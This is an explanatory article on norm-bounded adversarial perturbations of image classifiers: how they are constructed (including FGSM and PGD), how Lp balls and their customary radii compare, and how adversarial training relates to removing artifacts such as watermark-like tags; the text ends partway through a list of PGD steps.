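# Norm-bounded adversarial perturbations of images: how they are made, how they are used in training, and which artifacts they can remove

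## Adversarial examples, true labels and artifacts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks the same as the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture that still shows a panda after the change, but for which the network no longer returns "Panda". Researchers have studied such perturbations since 2013, partly as a security problem and partly to find out which properties of an image a classifier relies on. They also train classifiers on perturbed images with correct labels, hoping that the classifiers will stop relying on properties that small changes can destroy.

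### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. A grayscale image has one number per pixel, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and a color image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers commonly divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest step between stored values 1/255, or about 0.004. The values, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point x in a space with one dimension per value.

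Most experiments on norm-bounded perturbations use one of three datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) offers digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes tiny color photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet is far larger, and in this field the name normally means the subset prepared for a yearly competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This subset has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. Its photographs come from the web, and researchers scale them to a common size, which *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives as 256 × 256 pixels.

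| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Values per image | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, gray | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, color | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 256 × 256, color | 196,608 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation set) |

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one of k classes. It normally computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label y. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to y, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

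A training step moves each of the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds this direction from the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image, which has one entry per pixel value. Moving the pixel values along this input gradient raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, computes both gradients.

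Logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind, shows how closely the two gradients are related. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, it computes the score w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). If s is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, the gradient of the loss is −y·s·x with respect to the weights and −y·s·w with respect to the image. Training on an image therefore changes the weights in proportion to its pixel values. An attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the pixels on which the classifier relies most change the most. In a deep network, this holds only near a given image, because the slopes differ from image to image.

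### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attacks of this type grew out of work on spam filters and malware detectors, which spammers and malware writers try to evade by altering their messages and files. Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a general method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). The method follows the gradient step by step to lower the classifier's score for "malicious". If a step takes the altered sample more than a fixed distance from the original, the method moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

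They demonstrated the method on MNIST before turning to malware. They used 100 images to train a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, to distinguish 3s from 7s. The attack could alter a 3 by at most 5,000 gray levels in total, about as much as turning twenty pixels from white to black. The classifier reliably labeled the result a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. The team then added a term to the attack that draws the image towards known examples of the target class. Under the same limit, this version produced something like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The limit therefore allowed both a change that a reader would disregard and one that put the digit in doubt.

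The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They looked for the smallest perturbation r, by Euclidean length, that makes the classifier assign the image x + r to a chosen wrong class while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, then a leading network for ImageNet, classify a whole set of randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two steps of 1/255.

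Random noise of that size does far less damage. For one small MNIST network, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to people, accuracy was still 51%. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. A fair share of the examples also misled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the direction is not specific to one network.

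The result was surprising given Szegedy and colleagues' explicit premise that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later in the paper, they said more cautiously that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change the category.

### The dataset's label, the prediction and the true label

Researchers use "label" for three different things when they discuss a perturbed image x + δ. The dataset's label y is stored with the original image x. The prediction f(x + δ) is the class the classifier returns. The true label is the class careful human viewers would give the perturbed image, even if it differs from y. A classifier errs when its prediction differs from the true label, but experimenters nearly always compare the prediction with y because that is the label they have.

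A dataset's label can be wrong even when the image is unperturbed. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) used an algorithm to select suspicious test images and showed each to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. By this criterion, 0.15% of MNIST's test labels, 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels and 5.83% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. These are lower bounds because the workers did not check the images that the algorithm passed over.

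The ImageNet figure is much higher than the 0.3% found in the makers' own check, in which Russakovsky and colleagues counted 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Part of the gap comes from how errors are counted. ImageNet stores one label per photograph, but many photographs show several things. In 597 of the 2,916 cases that Northcutt and colleagues counted, most workers saw both the stored class and the algorithm's alternative, and in another 598 no answer had a majority. Still, most workers preferred the alternative for 1,428 images, almost 3% of the set. The dataset's label is therefore an excellent stand-in for the true label of an unperturbed image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a fair one in ImageNet, where some photographs have no single true label.

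### Why researchers limit the size of the change

Nobody has labeled the perturbed image, and no program can do it reliably. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the true label using a "labeling oracle", an imaginary function that returns the true label of any image, or a special "garbage" answer when the image shows none of the classes. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input deliberately made so that the classifier and the oracle disagree on it. The definition is sound but hard to use, because in practice the oracle is a group of people. Perturbing each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a hundred times during training would require five million human judgments.

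Researchers therefore restrict the change instead. They choose a norm, which measures the size of δ (for example, by the largest change to any single value), and a budget ε, and allow only perturbations whose norm is at most ε. They then assume that no allowed perturbation changes the true label. If the assumption holds, the dataset's label applies to every allowed version of the image, and nobody has to label it again. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described this as replacing the human labeler with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow (2018), recalled that the norm bound had been meant as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution would hopefully generalize to other problems.

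The assumption is safer when ε is smaller. It is well justified when every change is smaller than 1/255, because the file format discards differences of that size. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, about sixty times as much, so they needed a different argument. An MNIST pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", so a shift of a quarter of the range should not turn one into the other, and people can easily read the resulting images. This argument may not hold for other datasets or larger values of ε. Tramèr and colleagues later altered MNIST images so that people saw a different class, while staying within perturbation budgets that researchers use.

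Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could give any new image the label of its nearest labeled neighbor and never be wrong. So a usable bound will always be an approximation to what people see, and how good the approximation must be depends on the purpose.

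A norm bound may be the wrong approximation for security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. An attacker can cover a stop sign or knock it over, for example. The objection is weaker when the aim is to train a classifier not to rely on artifacts, because there is no attacker and what matters is whether the label copied from the original image is still right for the perturbed one.

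Researchers who use a norm bound also report two standard scores. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the bound. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every permitted perturbation, but an exact search is usually infeasible for deep networks, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defenses that later attacks had shown to be less robust than first reported.

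Clean and adversarial accuracy can differ greatly. A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had a clean accuracy of 98.4%, but its accuracy under attack with ε = 0.25 was 1%. For logistic regression, the attack they used is provably the strongest possible at a given ε. Both scores treat the dataset's label as correct, so if a perturbation really did turn a 3 into a 7, a classifier that answered "7" would be marked wrong.

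### Artifacts and core features

Neither score shows which properties of the image produced a correct answer. The best-known example is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. One was a deep neural network and the other an older design based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the statistics of small image patches. For each prediction, the team drew a heatmap that divides the classifier's score among the pixels. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap centered on the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag.

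About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and pictures of other things generally did not. To confirm that the tag mattered, the team cut it out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction switched from "car" to "horse".

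An artifact is a property of images that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine the true label. The source tag is an artifact because a horse is still a horse without it. The animal's shape is a core feature, a property that does determine the true label, so removing it would leave no horse in the picture. Many papers call artifacts "spurious features" or "shortcuts". They also use the term "Clever Hans" behavior, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats this behavior as the use of a shortcut.

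Artifacts can be more spread out than a tag. The Fisher vector classifier also recognized horses by wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding. The deep network, which had passed the test with the tag, identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software adds at the borders to make pictures square, because the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this artifact when they inspected the heatmaps by hand and found it only with an automated analysis of the whole dataset.

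People can disagree about whether a property is an artifact or a legitimate clue. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that the decision often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect the model to do. They also distinguish artifacts from adversarial perturbations. An artifact occurs naturally in many training images, and the classifier learns it from them, whereas an attacker computes a perturbation for one image after training.

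Suppose the Fisher vector classifier had also been trained on a copy of each picture, perturbed to raise the classifier's loss but with its original label. Since the classifier's score depends heavily on the tag, changing the tag would be an efficient way to raise the loss. With a large enough budget, the perturbation could erase the tag from horse pictures and draw one on cars. The tag would then no longer predict the label, and relying on it would not reduce the training loss. If the budget were too small, the tag would stay legible in every perturbed copy and still be a good sign of a horse, so nothing in the training would push the classifier to stop using it.

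Increasing the budget to remove the tag also allows more change to the horse, because the norm limits changes to both in the same way. If the perturbation turns the horse into something else or makes it unrecognizable, the label "horse" is false, and training on it teaches the classifier to ignore the animal's shape as well as the tag. The budget must therefore be large enough to alter the artifact but small enough to preserve the object's core features. Whether such a budget exists depends on how much change, measured in the chosen norm, it takes to remove the artifact and how much it takes to change the object. The answer may well differ between a tag that covers a few high-contrast pixels and a blue border along a whole side of the picture.

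## What changes to an image each norm ball allows

Erasing the tag changes a few values a lot, while recoloring the border changes many values, perhaps only a little. The norm determines which of these changes counts as small.

### The four balls

Let n be the number of values in an image and δ₁, …, δₙ the changes to them. For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm of the perturbation is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p),

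and the norm ball of radius ε contains every δ for which this number is at most ε. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists L0, L2 and L∞ as the measures in use, and some researchers also use L1.

- L0 counts the changes that are not zero. Its ball allows any change, however large, to at most ε values. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count the same. Some researchers count pixels instead of values, so recoloring one pixel can count as 1 or as 3.
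- L1 is |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. Its ball limits the total amount of change, which a perturbation can spend on a few values or spread over many.
- L2 is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length. Squaring makes large changes expensive: one change of 0.5 uses as much of the budget as a hundred changes of 0.05.
- L∞ is the largest |δᵢ|. Every value can move by ε at once, but none can move further.

For an image with only three values, the L1 ball is an octahedron with its corners on the axes, the L2 ball is a sphere and the L∞ ball is a cube. At a corner of the octahedron, only one value changes, by the full ε, while at a corner of the cube all three change by ε. Attacks tend towards these corners, so L1 attacks usually concentrate their changes on a few values and L∞ attacks change nearly all of them.

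### How the pixel range cuts the ball

The perturbed image must still be a valid image, so every value of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1. A value xᵢ can therefore fall by at most xᵢ and rise by at most 1 − xᵢ. These limits define a box, and the allowed perturbations are those in both the box and the norm ball. The shape of this set depends on the image.

For a photograph with only mid-gray pixels, an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits entirely within the valid pixel range. On MNIST, where most values are close to 0 or 1, the valid range removes about half of each value's interval, because a 0 can only rise and a 1 can only fall. With ε = 0.3, the background can rise to 0.3 and the strokes can fall to 0.7, so a fully inked stroke on an empty background keeps at least 40% of its contrast.

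Restricting the ball to the box of valid pixel values matters most for L1 because L1 radii are much larger numbers, as Croce and Hein (2021) pointed out in *Mind the Box*. They used a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10. Without the box, a single value could change by 12, which is twelve times its whole range. Inside the box, a perturbation must change at least twelve values to reach that radius.

They also found the perturbation in the cut ball that most increases a linear loss. It changes pixel values in order of gradient size, largest first, moving each to its limit, 0 or 1, until the budget runs out. If the pixel values are uniformly random, each change uses 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 allows slightly more than 24 changes among CIFAR-10's 3,072 values. Earlier L1 attacks handled the ball and the box one after the other, so they could not reach part of the allowed set and made classifiers look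 more robust than they were.

### Where the customary radii come from

| Dataset | Norm | Customary radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 12 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 |

The two best-known radii, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, come from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who trained and tested their networks at these radii in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The main text of the paper does not explain either choice. The MNIST radius is a little above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had defended with their argument about ink.

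Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attack that can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform gray, from which no classifier can recover the label. They used this to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which had been measured against a weak attack.

Later researchers mostly kept the same numbers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed the radii for their public leaderboards at 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these values from the literature and assumed that the true label should stay the same inside the ball. Croce and Hein likewise followed Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) in using a radius of 12 for L1. *SORA* (2026) still uses 8/255 on most of its datasets, citing consistency with previous work, but lowers the radius to 3/255 for the grayscale images of TissueMNIST to avoid accidentally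 changing true labels. The customary radii are thus based on precedent and a plausible assumption about labels rather than on a measurement of where labels change.

### Converting one norm into another

The sum of the squared changes is at least the largest square and at most n times the largest square. Taking roots gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

Squaring |δ₁| + … + |δₙ| produces all the squares plus cross terms that are never negative, so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁. For a bound in the other direction, note that the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Hence (‖δ‖₁/n)² ≤ ‖δ‖₂²/n, which rearranges to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂. Together:

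‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞.

All three norms are equal when only one value changes and furthest apart when every value changes by the same amount. If only k values change, k can replace n.

For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. A change of 8/255 (about 0.0314) to every value therefore has an L2 norm of 55.4 × 0.0314, or about 1.74, and an L1 norm of 3,072 × 0.0314, or about 96. These are about 3.5 times the usual L2 radius of 0.5 and 8 times the usual L1 radius of 12. Within that L2 radius, a perturbation can change at most 254 values by 8/255, or about one in twelve. A perturbation spread evenly over the whole image can change each value by up to about 2.3/255 within the L2 radius and just under 1/255 within the L1 radius.

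No customary ball for CIFAR-10 contains another, as a few simple changes show:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Customary balls that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn four black pixels white | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | L1 |
| Change one value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L1, L2 |
| Brighten every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L∞ |
| Brighten a patch of 9 × 9 pixels by 8/255 | 243 | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.031 | L1, L2, L∞ |

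A perturbation in the L1 ball can erase a four-pixel black mark on a white background, while one in the L∞ ball can only make the mark slightly paler. The L∞ ball allows a stronger tint over the whole picture than either of the other two balls.

Budgets that look similar under different norms are therefore not comparable. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) pairs an L∞ radius of 8/255 with an L2 radius of 0.5 and labels both "medium", although the two sets of allowed perturbations have very different shapes. The paper also measures the perturbations after they are clipped to the valid pixel range, which is useful because the nominal budget can be larger than the change an attack makes.

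The same caution applies to comparing robust accuracy across norms. When Croce and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 leaderboards, the best classifier on the L∞ list had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the best on the L2 list had 82.32%. Both came from the same team and had the same architecture. A larger L2 radius would have lowered the L2 figure, so the difference does not show that classifiers withstand L2 perturbations more easily.

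The same change to every value has a larger L2 norm in a larger image. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color image by 3/255 gives an L2 norm of about 4.6. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses this conversion, with some rounding, to match an L∞ radius of 3/255 to an L2 radius of 5. An L∞ radius applies to each value separately, so it doesn't need adjusting for image size. For this reason, Croce and colleagues kept 4/255 for all ImageNet classifiers, whatever resolution they use.

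### Sparse and smooth perturbations between L1 and L2

p can also take values other than the usual ones. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and sets of flower photographs and German traffic signs. To make the attacks comparable, they set the radius separately for each network, dataset and p, so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level.

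They measured sparsity in two ways. One was the Gini index, which economists use for the concentration of wealth. The other was the Hoyer measure,

(√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1),

which is 0 when all changes are equally large and 1 when only one value changes. To measure smoothness, they checked how little a perturbation changes under blurring or when a low-pass filter removes its fine detail, and how well each pixel's neighbors predict it.

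Smoothness rose with p and leveled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but it had a peak near 1.3, although people usually associate sparse perturbations with L1. The team attribute this mainly to using one attack for p = 1 and another for every higher p. That can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, the next value they tried, but hardly a peak at 1.3, so the cause of the peak remains unclear.

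Duhme and colleagues then rescaled each of the five scores to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p that made the lowest score as high as possible. The best p was mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. It was around 1.3 for convolutional networks and varied more for transformers, where it was often 1.4 to 1.5. These values are best only according to the five scores, which are calculated by formulas that don't involve a human viewer.

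The team also trained copies of the networks on perturbed images, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Against these copies, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image to succeed. A small p thus favors sparse changes, but the resulting perturbation also depends on which perturbations the classifier already resists.

### Whether L1 attacks need large changes

An L1 attack can put its budget into a few large changes, but it may not need to. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 radius ε fixed and capped the change to any single value at c. A perturbation δ of an image x then had to satisfy ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. They lowered c in stages from 1, which is no cap, to 2/255.

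They ran three L1 attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, giving 18 combinations: a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. The L1 radius was 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. In every combination, the largest change could be capped at 32/255 or lower while the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. At the tightest caps that met this threshold, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, while its largest change shrank by 80%.

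Shirian and colleagues measured how widely a perturbation spreads by its effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. For one attack on the ImageNet ResNet-50, they compared capped and uncapped perturbations with nearly the same L1 norm. The cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770. An attack has to apply the cap during its search, because trimming a finished perturbation works much less well. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it respected the cap throughout, but on 4% when the team cut its finished perturbations down to the cap.

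The 97% figure compares each attack with its own uncapped version, which was not always a strong baseline. Against the vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed perturbations that work. Still, when the team ran two of the attacks with more computation on CIFAR-10, both kept about 96% of their improved success.

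Results for adversarially trained networks were less uniform. Against a transformer trained on L∞ perturbations, one attack fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A second attack retained at least 95% at a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Ordinarily trained classifiers, at least, are vulnerable to L1 perturbations in which no single change is large.

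### Norms as measures of visual similarity

The reasons for using norms are largely practical. A simple calculation shows whether a perturbation lies inside a ball, so two laboratories that use the same norm and radius test classifiers against the same set of perturbations. This let Croce and colleagues rank more than 120 evaluations on common terms. Projection is also easy. If a perturbation falls outside an L∞ ball, clipping the change to each pixel value to the range from −ε to ε brings it back inside.

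Norms also differ in how well they separate classes. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) compares distances between MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair by L1, a 7 and a 9, are 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 in L2. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 is a perturbation with an L1 norm of 235 and an L2 norm of 8.4. An L1 or L2 ball around the 7 that is big enough to allow this faint change would also contain the 9. The L∞ ball of radius 0.3 does not contain the 9, because at least one pixel differs by 0.996 between the two digits. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better than L∞ in other examples.

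L∞ has its own weakness, since it doesn't measure how many values change. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L∞ reasonable but arbitrary, because both the number of changed pixels and the largest change matter to a human observer. *RAID* (2025) also warns that an L∞ bound alone is not enough to determine how much an image is distorted, and avoids calling its own perturbations imperceptible even at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that, by one learned measure of visual distance, an attack at 8/255 was about as noticeable as cropping two pixels and resizing.

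Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued more generally, in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because a slight shift or rotation can move almost every edge in a picture while leaving it looking much the same. In their two examples, a dog and a horse at CIFAR-10's resolution, such a transformation changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values and had an L2 norm of at least 15.83. The norm balls customarily used are far too small to contain these changes, so training on perturbations from them does not guarantee robustness to such shifts and rotations.

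To show that a perturbation with a small norm can still mislead people, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Some saw the originals, some saw adversarial examples designed to mislead only a classifier, and some saw examples designed to mislead people as well. At an L2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 93% on the originals, 89% on the ordinary adversarial examples and 57% on those designed to mislead people. The two kinds of perturbation had the same norm, so the norm cannot explain the difference in accuracy. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, the accuracies were 91%, 79% and 36%. On MNIST, a team member edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average, and people gave the edited digits their original label 3% of the time.

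The CIFAR-10 experiments used an L2 distance of 6, twelve times the 0.5 that is usual now, and an L∞ radius of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. They show that a norm does not determine what people see, but they do not show that the usual balls contain images with a different true label. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it might be impossible to mislead people at lower thresholds.

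## Finding the worst perturbation inside a ball of fixed radius

With an L∞ radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, from eight steps below the original to eight above. The ball can hold 17^3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. No program can try them all, so an attack uses the input gradient to search for one with a high loss. The quality of this search matters for training as well as testing, because the classifier trains on an image without a given artifact only if the attack finds a perturbation that erases it.

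### Maximizing a linear loss over each ball

The attacker wants the δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε that makes the loss at x + δ as large as possible. Close to x, the loss changes almost linearly:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

Here g is the input gradient at x, and g·δ is g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, we maximize g·δ over the ball. Each δᵢ should have the same sign as gᵢ, so that it adds |gᵢ|·|δᵢ| to the loss. The best sizes for the δᵢ depend on which norm defines the ball.

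- L∞: Every value can move by ε without using up anyone else's share, so all of them do. The best perturbation is δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), and it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.
- L2: The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂·‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two. It is largest when δ points along the gradient, so δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.
- L1: Each unit of budget spent on value i gains |gᵢ|, so the whole budget goes to the value j with the largest gradient. Then δⱼ = ε·sign(gⱼ), every other change is zero, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖∞.

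In each case the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L∞ are each other's duals and L2 is its own. For p between 1 and infinity, the size of the best change to each value is proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1). With p = 1.5, for example, q is 3, so a value with twice the gradient changes four times as much.

### A linear classifier with three weights

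Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b from three pixel values, with weights w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), and answers "horse" when the score is positive. An image of a horse has a score of 0.06. This is its margin, the amount by which the score must fall to reach the decision boundary. Because the score is linear in the pixel values, the most that a perturbation of radius ε can lower it is ε times the dual norm of w. The smallest radius that reaches the boundary is therefore the margin divided by the dual norm.

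| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of w | Radius that reaches the boundary | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.06 | (−0.06, +0.06, −0.06) |
| L2 | √0.38 ≈ 0.616 | about 0.097 | (−0.079, +0.047, −0.032) |
| L1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | (−0.12, 0, 0) |

The signs are opposite to those of the weights because the attacker is lowering the score. A radius slightly larger than the one in the table changes the answer.

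These figures assume that every pixel value can change as much as the attack requires. If the first value is only 0.05, it can fall only to 0, which lowers the score by 0.025. An L1 attack must then raise the second value by about 0.117 to lower the score by the remaining 0.035, so the required radius grows from 0.12 to about 0.167. The L∞ radius grows only from 0.06 to 0.07.

### Why tiny changes add up

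Goodfellow and colleagues used the L∞ case to explain why imperceptible perturbations can have large effects. If a linear score has n weights with average magnitude m, the worst L∞ perturbation shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

With 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the shift is typically εm√n, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation shifts the score √n, or about 55, times as much, which helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less harmful than a computed perturbation. The worst perturbations in the usual L2 and L1 balls for CIFAR-10 would shift the same score by about 0.28 and 0.12. The L1 shift doesn't grow with n, so the argument applies mainly to L∞.

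Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. A network built from such components is linear within each of many small regions of image space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions that straight lines cross and found that lines in the direction of Goodfellow's attack cross more of them than lines in random directions. It concluded that the linear explanation is false.

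The count rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. But it does not measure how much the slope changes between regions, and the loss can rise fairly steadily across many of them. Mądry and colleagues found that as successful perturbations get larger, their directions agree less with the gradient at the original image, and some even point partly against it. A single linear approximation is therefore a useful start when the ball is small but becomes unreliable as the ball grows.

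### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the L∞ solution once:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g),

after which the attack clips x′ to the valid pixel range. It needs one gradient computation, about as much work as one training step on the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, a convolutional version had an error rate of 87.15%.

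A larger radius does not always make a one-step attack more effective. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates on ImageNet that stay between 63% and 69% for radii from 2 to 32 gray levels. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one and many more, but one step along the original gradient makes little use of the additional ones. The survey also describes an L2 version, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs.

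FGSM remains a quick first test. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, used it alongside stronger attacks, reasoning that a classifier that fails against FGSM cannot be robust in any meaningful sense. An attack that recomputes the gradient at each step may still fool a classifier that withstands FGSM.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss, hence the name. The attack works as follows:

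1. Choose a random δ inside the ball. Some versions start from zero.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α in the best direction for the norm, which is α·sign(g) for L∞ and α·g/‖g‖₂ for L2.
4. If δ is now outside the ball, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, or stop as soon as the classifier errs.
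7. Restart from another random δ, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

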